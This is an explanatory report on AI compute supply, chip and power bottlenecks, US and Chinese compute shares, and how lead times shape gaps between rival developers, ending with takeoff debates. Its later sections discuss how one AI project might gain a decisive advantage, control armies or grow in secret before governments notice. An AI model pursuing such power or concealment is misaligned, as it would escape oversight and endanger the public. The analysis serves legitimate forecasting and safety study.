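If the company buys gas engines that supply another 4 GW, it can use only 3 GW of that, because it lacks buildings for the rest. The limiting shortage can change like this within months. Chipmakers ran short of packaging in late 2024, then of memory, and of packaging again by mid-2026.

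The shortage that limits one company may not limit the world's total compute. If a developer in Texas can't get power, other companies buy the chips it would have bought, and total compute hardly changes. A chip shortage lowers the total, although buyers who ordered early are affected least.

The constraint also depends on how much a developer spends. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives these rough estimates:

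| Investment in compute | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data center or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a fab | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new leading-edge fab | 4 to 5 years |

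Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026. Both companies mostly rent their compute, so others pay for construction, but their demand is now so large that meeting it depends on how fast fabs can raise output.

### How fast AI compute has grown

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Growth was about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 reached the market. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant, and Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its new Rubin chips when Epoch AI made the estimate.

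Epoch AI counts compute in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. If chips take three months to install, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* assumes, about 16 million of these were running by then. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will ship another 23 million in 2026.

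Part of the growth comes from better chips. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, rose by about 65 percent to roughly 800,000, while the total computing power of those shipments doubled. Raw compute, measured in peak operations, also leaves out improvements in memory and in the links between chips. Accounting for these, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute had grown 2.6-fold.

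Older data show a similar pace. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) uses public information on more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, each with at least 1 percent of the performance of the largest AI supercomputer at the time. The performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months. But the dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world total and depends on what owners disclose, so it is better evidence about the largest systems than about everyone's compute. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the dataset's Chinese figures as a lower bound.

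So waits of several years for fabs, turbines and grid connections have not stopped total compute from more than doubling every year.

### Who owns the compute and who uses it

A rival's compute share is the fraction of the world's AI compute it controls. Estimates depend heavily on whether they count the chips a company owns or the chips it uses.

Five large US companies known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google has the most, with about a quarter of all compute sold since 2022, and three quarters of Google's share is in TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* The figures for the other four owners in this table come from Epoch AI by way of longform.social, and the figures for use come from Epoch AI.

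| Company | Owned, in H100-equivalents | Used by its leading AI developer, end of 2025 (90 percent range) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million | 1.6 million (1.0 to 2.5), by Google DeepMind |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 million | Not estimated |
| Amazon | About 2.5 million | Not estimated |
| Meta | About 2.25 million | 1.0 million (0.6 to 1.6), by Meta Superintelligence Labs |
| Oracle | Just over 1 million | Not estimated |
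| OpenAI | Very little | 1.7 million (1.3 to 2.2) |
| Anthropic | Very little | 1.2 million (0.8 to 1.7) |
| SpaceXAI | Most of what it uses | 0.6 million (0.6 to 0.7) |

OpenAI was probably the largest user, with about 11 percent of the 16 million H100-equivalents then running. The five developers together used about 38 percent. Much of the rest went to other cloud customers and to older uses, such as choosing ads and posts for Google's and Meta's users.

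OpenAI and Anthropic can grow only if a cloud company has capacity to lease them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes how cloud companies choose between renting out their chips and giving them to their own AI teams. Google does both, so DeepMind competes with outside customers for Google's chips. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, which suggests its own AI division was short of something other than compute, such as customers.

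Money may become a tighter limit. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the five hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then need to borrow more, sell shares or draw down their savings to keep up the pace. But in its August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

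About 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's analysis of customs records, which also counts the chips China makes itself. Another Epoch AI count, of large clusters, gave the US about three quarters and China 15 percent in May 2025. Other countries have little. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than Amazon's New Carlisle site, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

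A chip's location doesn't settle who uses it. US companies run data centers abroad, and Chinese companies can rent compute outside China.

### China has the power but not the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026. Together they would have the computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much computing as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

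China could easily power all of these chips. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia runs about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. At that rate, Huawei's entire 2026 chip output would need less than 2 GW. The solar and wind farms China built in 2025 alone supply about 70 GW on average.

Ample power makes it easier for China to use inefficient chips. Horinger has 7 percent of the computing capacity of xAI's Colossus 2 but uses about 14 percent as much power, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A Chinese developer can tolerate that inefficiency, but spare electricity doesn't increase its supply of chips.

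Huawei's biggest shortage is high-bandwidth memory. Half of its 2026 chips, about 750,000, use a slower kind of memory instead. Another 430,000 depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier years, and 80,000 on other smuggled memory. Chinese factories supply enough high-bandwidth memory for only about 240,000 chips.

Those factories are expanding quickly, but more memory won't be enough for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese suppliers can provide in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying 11 by 9 gives a 99-fold gap, so with only Chinese memory Huawei would produce about 1 percent of Nvidia's output in 2028. If it also smuggled in ten times as much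 memory as China makes, it would reach about 11 percent.

By then the weakness of the chips themselves will be a growing part of the problem. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy EUV lithography machines. Epoch AI expects SMIC to fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC until at least 2030. Chinese chips also have less mature software, which is one reason Chinese developers prefer Western chips when they can get them, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

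US export rules are the main cause of these shortages. They cover advanced memory and chipmaking machines as well as Nvidia's best chips, but the US has repeatedly changed the rules for Nvidia's weaker and older models. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse license applications for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, and began to consider them case by case.

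Exports of Nvidia's H200 could greatly increase China's compute. Each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so three million would provide more than three times Huawei's 2026 output. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting that many in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. But the Institute for Progress, a US think tank that favors strict controls, put the number made for China at only 250,000 when Nvidia reportedly moved some H200 production capacity to Rubin chips.

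The Institute for Progress argues that each H200 sold to China deprives the US of more compute than China gains, because the same production capacity could have made a better chip for an American buyer. That is true only while chips are scarce. If American buyers lacked the electricity to run more chips, selling an H200 to China would deprive them of little compute.

Smugglers have also supplied a large part of China's compute. Epoch AI estimates that China had received between 290,000 and 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI compute. Some of the smuggled chips may have come through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

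China trails the US by much less in models than in hardware. Chinese models have trailed the best US ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Export controls have more clearly limited the amount of AI China can run than the quality of its best models.

### Is power the main limit in the US?

Many analysts think electricity is the main obstacle for US developers. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* calls it the primary bottleneck and blames slow grid connections more than a lack of energy. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* made a similar case in 2025. Anthropic has urged the US government to speed up permits and grid connections, pointing out how much more power China adds each year. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in November 2025 that China would win the AI race, citing its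 advantage in power.

The long waits for grid connections and turbines support this view, as do the power delays at Colossus 2 and the Texas audit.

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) calls the argument overstated. Power is a modest part of the cost of AI compute, so developers can pay far more than other customers to get it sooner. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) put the cost of an H100 at about $30,000 and its power needs at about 1.7 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. A new gas plant with carbon capture would add as much as $4,000 per chip in construction costs and about $2,000 in running costs, or 20 percent of the chip's price in total.

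The report expected the figure to rise to 40 percent by 2030. By then a dollar would buy eight times as much computing, and each unit of computing would use a quarter as much electricity. A dollar's worth of chips would therefore use twice as much electricity.

The 2024 report assumed that gas plants without carbon capture cost about $900 per kilowatt, while recent estimates are $2,000 to $2,500. But the report's 20 percent figure already allowed for $2,500, because it included the cost of carbon capture, which developers aren't building.

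Developers are willing to pay more for power because it is a small share of their costs, but that doesn't mean anyone can supply it. On-site generators are becoming scarce too. Paying more has helped a few developers build very quickly, but most growth so far has relied on the grid.

Evidence from 2026 nevertheless suggests that chips have limited total computing capacity more than power has. Hyperscalers faced growing order backlogs for Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips, according to the Institute for Progress, and said that a lack of compute kept them from meeting demand for their cloud services. Packaging and memory were still scarce, and TSMC kept selling everything it could make despite its worries about idle chips. If power had been the main limit everywhere, unused chips would have piled up and buyers would have cut their orders.

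If the chip shortage ended, power would probably soon become the limit. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. If each needs as much power as a GB300, they will require 13 GW for computing equipment and 16 to 18 GW in total. The US share of 72 percent would be 11 to 13 GW, not counting TPUs and other chips. The whole US added about 53 GW of large power plants in 2025, but many were solar farms, which average only a fraction of their rated output. If chipmakers suddenly doubled their output, there would not be enough power to run many of the extra chips.

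Which shortage holds back an individual US developer depends on when it placed its orders. A hyperscaler that can move chips among sites in many states is mostly short of chips. A newcomer may be short of both chips and power, but one that has a chip contract and only recently joined the Texas grid-connection queue is short of power.

### How the 2024 forecast has held up

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Epoch AI concluded that developers could keep making their largest training runs four times bigger each year. A run using about 2 × 10^29 arithmetic operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took, would be feasible by 2030. Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit and chip manufacturing the second.

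| Forecast in 2024 | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| About 30 GW of AI data centers in the US by 2030 | Probably about 30 GW already |
| Single sites of 1 to 5 GW by 2030 | Colossus 2 above 1.2 GW of IT power |
| AI chip production grows by 30 to 100 percent a year | TSMC's packaging capacity grew by about 120 percent a year in 2024 and 2025 |
| Enough chips by 2030 to train one model on 100 million H100-equivalents (range 20 million to 400 million) | OpenAI used 1.7 million for all purposes at the end of 2025 |
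| A training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030 | Largest run with a public estimate: about 5 × 10^26 |

The power forecast was far too low. Epoch AI had assumed that total US data center capacity would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, in line with utilities' plans, and that ordinary computing would need 60 GW of it, leaving 30 GW for AI. But AI data centers worldwide had already reached about 30 GW by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

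Two rough calculations put the US near 30 GW now. The first takes the US's 72 percent share of the 2025 total, about 22 GW, and adds at least 11 GW for Nvidia's 2026 chips once they are all running. The second uses the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database, which can use about 20 GW and hold an estimated 46 percent of the world's compute. That implies about 43 GW worldwide and 31 GW in the US. As recently as August 2025, Epoch AI was using a US baseline of only 5 GW, so part of the apparent jump must come from better counting.

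Epoch AI called its power estimate conservative because the estimate assumed no expansion beyond what utilities and independent analysts expected. Epoch AI thought gas plants could be built in under two years and did not foresee the turbine shortage. It also did not foresee that developers would power gigawatt sites with dozens of small generators, which let some of them avoid the shortage.

The chip forecast has done better. If OpenAI's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of world chip sales, it will have about 170 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2030. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025. The same share in 2030 would be 85 million, close to the central forecast. A training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would be 400 times as large as the largest known run. Epoch AI has measured roughly fivefold yearly growth since 2020, and at that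 rate training runs would reach this size in less than four years.

Packaging and memory held back the total in 2025 and 2026, although Epoch AI had expected power to be the first limit. Packaging grew faster than the top of the forecast range, but demand grew faster still. Power could still become the first limit by 2030, since chipmakers can expand packaging in a year or two, while a new customer for a large gas turbine may have to wait until 2031.

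## What do lead times do to the gap between two rivals?

A simple argument suggests that lead times keep AI rivals close together:

1. How capable a developer's AI can become depends on its compute.
2. New compute takes years to obtain.
3. Every rival faces the same delays.
4. Therefore no rival can pull far ahead of the others quickly.

A company that wants far more compute than it has already ordered must wait years for it. But a small developer can rent chips almost at once, and a large one may have sites about to open. xAI avoided much of the wait in Memphis by reusing an empty factory.

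Some rivals face longer delays than others. A customer that reserved a gas turbine in 2024 will get it years before one that orders in 2026. China has plenty of electricity but can't buy the machines it needs to make the best chips. The Carnegie Endowment found that data center projects move faster in the US than in most other countries, though it calls the US lead fragile because grid, permit and political problems are getting worse.

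The conclusion wouldn't follow even if all the premises were true, because two rivals may already be growing at different rates, and a lead time only limits how soon either can change its rate.

### When one rival decides to grow faster

Suppose developers A and B have equal compute and both double it every year. A then decides to quadruple its compute every year, while B continues as before. If new capacity takes three years to arrive, both keep doubling until then, because they have already ordered the capacity for those years. After that, the ratio of A's compute to B's doubles every year.

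| Year | A's compute ÷ B's, three-year lead time | A's compute ÷ B's, one-year lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 | 8 | 32 |

A reaches an 8-to-1 lead in year 6 with the three-year lead time and in year 4 with the one-year lead time. The longer lead time delays the gap by two years but doesn't prevent it.

B would probably respond, and the size of the gap then depends on how quickly. If B learns of A's plan after one year and places equally large orders, its extra compute arrives one year after A's. A's lead stops growing at 2 to 1, whether the lead time is one year or three.

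Long lead times widen the gap if B doesn't learn about A's new compute early. Suppose B reacts only when it sees what A can do with that compute, six months after it starts to arrive. With a one-year lead time, B is 18 months behind and the gap reaches 2.8 to 1. With a three-year lead time, B is three and a half years behind and the gap reaches 11 to 1.

A's orders can also lengthen B's wait. If they take up so much factory capacity that B has to wait five years instead of three, B's extra compute arrives three years after A's even if B reacts within a year, and the gap is then 8 to 1.

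No company could quadruple its compute every year for long. The world's AI compute has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a company that started with OpenAI's 11 percent share and kept quadrupling would need the world's entire supply in less than five years. Its growth would then depend on how fast chipmakers could expand.

### When the leader has already placed its orders

Suppose A and B start with equal compute, but A's committed pipeline triples its compute every year while B's only doubles. After three years A has 27 times its original compute and B has 8 times, so A is about 3.4 times as large. If the lead time is three years, B can't change this, even if it places enormous orders on the first day.

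B can catch up later only by growing faster than A. In the table's scenario, B orders enough on the first day to quadruple its capacity every year once the new capacity begins to arrive, while A keeps tripling its own.

| Lead time | A's largest lead | When B catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 to 1 | After 2.4 years |
| 3 years | 3.4 to 1 | After 7.2 years |
| 5 years | 7.6 to 1 | After 12 years |

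Lead times protect a developer that invested early, because they delay rivals that start later. For example, a developer may already have GE Vernova turbines due before 2031, while a competitor starting now can't easily get any that early.

A long queue mostly favors whoever joined it first, but early investors take a risk because they have to pay for chips and power years before they know how much they can sell. Their equipment also ages. A late starter fills its new buildings with newer chips that do more work per watt, so it may need fewer gigawatts to catch up.

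### How much is a compute lead worth?

Eight times as much compute doesn't make a company's AI eight times as smart. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that ten times as much training compute lowered a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only about 11 percent. Small reductions in loss can greatly improve what a model can do, but a developer still needs several times as much compute as its rivals to get a clear advantage from compute alone.

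Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete with them. Many Chinese developers are in roughly that position. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

A developer with less compute could try to invent better methods, but Epoch AI doubts that it would have an advantage in doing so. Testing new methods takes a lot of compute, and rich companies can pay more for researchers. OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed many of the most important innovations, including modern language models and reasoning models.

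Copying an advance is easier than making it first. A small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several other developers followed within months. One of them, DeepSeek, used about 4 × 10^24 operations to train its R1 model, a tenth of Epoch AI's rough guess for o1. But leaders also copy smaller rivals, especially those that publish their methods.

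The most useful shortcut is distillation, the industry's loose term for training a model on a better model's answers. Epoch AI guesses it can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. It works less well for very small models. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 percent. A model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) trained on R1's answers scored 72.6 percent, but one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. Distillation also depends on the leader letting others use its best model.

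These shortcuts help explain why smaller rivals stay fairly close. Much of the evidence concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of them come from Chinese developers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of how far these models trail the best closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, looks only at hacking. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public tests with results on private ones, which are harder for developers to train for.

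| Models | What the test measures | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight, 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open-weight, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight | 9 public tests | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
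| Open-weight | 8 private tests | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Chinese, since 2023 | General ability | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

The larger gap on private tests suggests that public scores flatter the followers. Results also depend on which tests a developer chooses to report. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published in July 2026, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

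The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be roughly 17 months behind if compute were all that mattered. That is an overestimate, because software has also improved over the same period. Chinese models have been only seven months behind, which corresponds to a 2.6-fold difference in compute at that growth rate. This fits Epoch AI's view that copying and distillation make up for part of a tenfold compute gap but not all of it.

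By the same conversion, A's 3.4-to-1 lead would equal about nine months of progress, and an 8-to-1 lead about 15 months, if B copied nothing.

Copying can't close the whole gap, though. If A and B had equally good models, A could still run eight times as many copies on eight times the compute. Epoch AI warns that a leader could use those copies to speed up its own research, which would widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

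### Head starts and the speed of takeoff

Whether a lead of several months is dangerous depends on how fast AI is improving, as Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014). He used "takeoff" for the transition from AI that matches humans to AI that far surpasses them. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives his three speeds: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

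The leader can finish the takeoff before anyone else begins if its head start is longer than the takeoff, but if the head start is much shorter, several projects go through the takeoff together. With a lead of seven months, a developer could complete a three-month takeoff before its rival started. If the takeoff required new fabs and lasted four years, the rival would begin when the leader was only about 15 percent of the way through. Lead times therefore make a decisive advantage less likely as long as the takeoff depends on new hardware.

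Bostrom thought the leader might win even without a fast takeoff, because growth could speed up after what he called the crossover, the point after which most of an AI's improvement comes from its own work. This could turn a modest lead into a large one. But before the crossover, most improvement comes from the rest of the world, as Katja Grace pointed out in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a discussion of Bostrom's book. Other projects would benefit from the same improvements.

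In that discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether a single project could get big enough. A team with $1 billion a year that became 10,000 times as productive would do $10 trillion worth of work, a modest fraction of the world economy. Today's developers start from a much larger base, and one spending $40 billion a year, about what Anthropic spends on compute, would need only a 250-fold increase to reach $10 trillion. Another participant objected that a project doesn't need to outproduce the world if it can control a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of every country in the northern hemisphere.

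Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that even a gradual takeoff could produce a winner. His reasoning was that AI could make technology advance 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, so a lead that once took 30 years to build would take 0.3 to 3 years. According to a summary of the post, the argument fails if secrets also leak ten times faster. Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of the post's key arguments had an important flaw. The original post also assumes that everything speeds up together. If research became 30 times faster but a fab still took three years to build, a one-year lead in research would not give the leader 30 years' worth of new factories.

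Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) offers a model of how a lead might widen. (Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.) If two economies grow at the same constant rate, the ratio between them never changes. But if AI does the work, an economy can spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which produce more output. A larger economy might then grow faster than a smaller one. The model's equation is

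Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is the time in years and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Suppose that k is 0.1, A starts at 1 and B at 0.8. A is 1.25 times as large as B at the start, 1.5 times after five years and 3.5 times after nine years. A's size would become infinite in year 10, so the equation can't hold for that long.

The equation assumes that output becomes new capacity immediately. Suppose instead that new capacity takes three years to build, so an economy's growth rate depends on its size three years earlier, and that both economies keep their starting growth rates for the first three years. A's lead still widens, but considerably more slowly. After nine years A is about 1.6 times as large as B, instead of 3.5 times.

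Forethought also considers whether one company could outgrow the world. It imagines a company that gets $1 trillion of factories and robots and has nine months before rivals match its AI. If that equipment doubled itself every month, the company would end up with $512 trillion of it, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. If doubling took a year, Forethought's original estimate for the period just after AI matches humans, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion. Forethought has since said that faster doubling is more plausible than it first thought.

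### Hanson and Yudkowsky on shared growth

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one AI could suddenly outgrow everyone else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, later published their exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is their word for an AI rapidly improving itself.)

Hanson argued that progress in any one place depends on progress almost everywhere else. His main example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 the team gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Yet it never raced ahead of the rest of the industry, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson attributed this to useful tools needing thousands of small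 improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Trade also spreads the gains, because the winner's success enriches its suppliers, who can then sell better products to the winner's rivals. Hanson thought futurists underestimated how much companies depend on one another and too often imagined small groups that could make everything they needed.

Yudkowsky agreed that dependence on suppliers slows a group down. Engelbart could write better software, but he could not improve the chips he had to buy from Intel or the electricity he had to buy from the power company. Yudkowsky also recognized that the need for new factories keeps rivals in balance. If a laboratory announces a chip that is 50 percent better, nobody gains a military advantage overnight, because somebody first has to build a factory to make it.

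He replied that this protection disappears once a group can make its own inputs. He imagined tiny factories that could build copies of themselves, and digital copies of human researchers that thought 10,000 times as fast as people. A group that was 50 minutes ahead would have almost a year of extra research time. It could use each improvement immediately to make the next one, so its lead might grow very large.

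Yudkowsky accepted that self-copying factories might arrive gradually, with many countries keeping pace. He expected AI to be less balanced because he thought a few key insights would matter more and improvements would be hard to share between different AI designs. He also thought existing computers could do far more than anyone yet knew how to make them do.

On hardware, the industry in 2026 looks much more like Hanson's description. No AI developer makes its own advanced chips, lithography machines or large turbines. Developers' suppliers also sell to their competitors, and competitors even rent compute to one another, as SpaceX does to Anthropic and Google. Forethought takes seriously the possibility that one country could outgrow the rest, but points out that no country can make advanced chips alone. If the US cut itself off, it would have to rediscover everything ASML has learned before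 it could expand its chip production.

This evidence is much weaker against a lead from software, since better software can run on chips a developer already has. Hanson objected to that possibility separately, calculating that an AI would need to become more than 10^20 times as capable to go from unimportant to taking over the world. He saw no good reason to expect this within a week. Yudkowsky answered that much of the growth would happen over several years beforehand, and that a two-year takeoff would still support his argument.

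### How much notice governments get

Hanson replied that if a two-year takeoff became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky thought that keeping it secret for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

A rival that needs new buildings has a harder time growing in secret, because satellites can photograph a large data center long before it opens. At Abilene, the first building started running about 16 months after crews began clearing land. A new fab would give two or three years' notice. Applications for permits and grid connections may reveal a project even earlier. But at xAI's first Memphis site, outsiders had only 131 days from the first visible work until the first 100,000 chips were running.

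Governments can also learn little about a developer's plans from construction. The same building can serve millions of ordinary customers or train a much more powerful model, and it looks the same from above either way.

A worried government can try to slow the leader or build up a rival. Slowing the leader can be quick. When Governor Abbott ordered an audit of Texas data centers in August 2026, ERCOT stopped letting large new ones switch on. Courts may take much longer, as in the dispute over xAI's Southaven turbines.

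A government that wants to build up a rival has to wait in the same queues as everyone else. If it decides in December 2026 to match the largest American developers, it can't count on getting many EUV machines before 2029 or large GE Vernova turbines before 2031. It can speed up permits and offer money, but neither will get it a turbine the following year. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that even an ambitious European strategy would reduce the US share of world compute by only about 9 percentage points. Part of that change would come from US companies building in Europe, which would not give Europe an independent rival.

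Early notice could also make a race worse. Hanson warned that if each side believes the other is seeking total victory, both will stop cooperating and put everything into winning. He added that governments often overestimate the advantage of being first and have wasted money on many technology races. A government that sees a foreign data center being built may therefore order more chips, even though an agreement to limit both sides would be safer.

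Governments use export controls to take advantage of long lead times. A ban on chip sales can take effect within days, while the target country may need years to build its own supply. Anthropic argues that tighter controls on chips, together with action against distillation, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. At the recent growth rate of training runs, that lead would correspond to 5 to 25 times as much compute. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from such a policy. A government can lift a ban in a day, but the fabs that the other country started in response will keep making chips for decades.

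## How far can a rival pull ahead on the hardware it already has?

A developer can get more out of its AI without adding a single chip. If it finds a way to train an equally good model with half the computation, its existing chips can do twice as much. Analysts account for such gains with a measure called effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × software efficiency

Suppose A and B own identical sets of chips and neither adds any for a year. A makes its software ten times as efficient, and B makes its software three times as efficient. A then has about 3.3 times as much effective compute as B (10 ÷ 3). In the earlier example where A built faster than B, a lead of that size took three years. If both kept improving at these rates on the same chips, A's lead would be about 11 to 1 after two years and 37 to 1 after three.

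Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, divide a company's effective compute by the compute needed to run one AI researcher to get the number of AI researchers the company could run. Chips that can run 10,000 copies today could run 100,000 if the software that runs the copies became ten times as efficient.

### How fast software has improved

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. Their margin of error was wide, from five to 14 months, or a yearly gain of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

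Most single improvements are small. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI agent that searches for better algorithms, found changes that cut a language model's training time by 1 percent. A developer would need about 110 improvements of that size to triple its efficiency.

Some of the past gains also depended on having more hardware. Earlier work had put the total improvement between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the important innovations on small models, but even after adding results from other studies, they could account for less than 100-fold. Much of the rest came from methods that help more as models grow, above all the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, which most of today's language models use.

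A developer with fixed hardware may therefore improve its software more slowly than the historical average suggests. A small rival that copies a large one's method may also gain less from it.

### When AI does the research

So far, people have done most of the work of improving AI software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers what would happen if AI could do all of it. AI systems would make the software more efficient, so the same chips could run more of these systems, or smarter ones, which would then improve the software further. The result could be rapid, self-reinforcing progress, called a software intelligence explosion.

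Diminishing returns work against this loop, because researchers find the easy improvements first. The stronger effect is determined by a returns parameter, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last if the parameter is above 1, and takes longer if it is below 1.

The next table shows how much this matters if AI does all the research, the number of AI researchers rises in step with software efficiency, and the first doubling takes one month.

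| Returns parameter | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19 percent longer | 25 months |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11 percent shorter | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 29 percent shorter | 3.3 months |

Forethought's Tom Davidson has used a central guess of about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so the evidence doesn't rule out a loop that dies out. In 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that an explosion would have about a 60 percent chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress at the recent pace into less than one year through better software alone, and about a 20 percent chance of fitting in more than ten years of progress.

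Training a new generation of AI can take months, which can limit how quickly a developer pulls ahead. If every generation took three months to train, a developer would get only four a year, however quickly its AI researchers worked. Forethought thinks there are plausible ways around this, such as using a more efficient method to train an equally good model in less time, or improving a finished model without retraining it from scratch.

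### Experiments need chips

The other obstacle Forethought examines is that researchers have to test their ideas, and a fixed stock of chips can run only a limited number of tests. A million AI researchers sharing those chips might achieve little more than a thousand would.

Economists use a constant-elasticity formula to describe how well one input can replace another. For AI research it is

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

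where Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute for experiments, L is research labor (human or AI) and a is the weight on compute. The lower r is, the harder it is to make up for missing compute with more labor.

Suppose that K, L and Y all start at 1 and a is 0.5. The developer then adds AI researchers but no chips.

| Research labor | Pace if r = −1 | Pace if r = −0.2 | Pace if r is almost 0 |
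|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 6.0 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 million times | 2.0 times | 24 times | 1,000 times |
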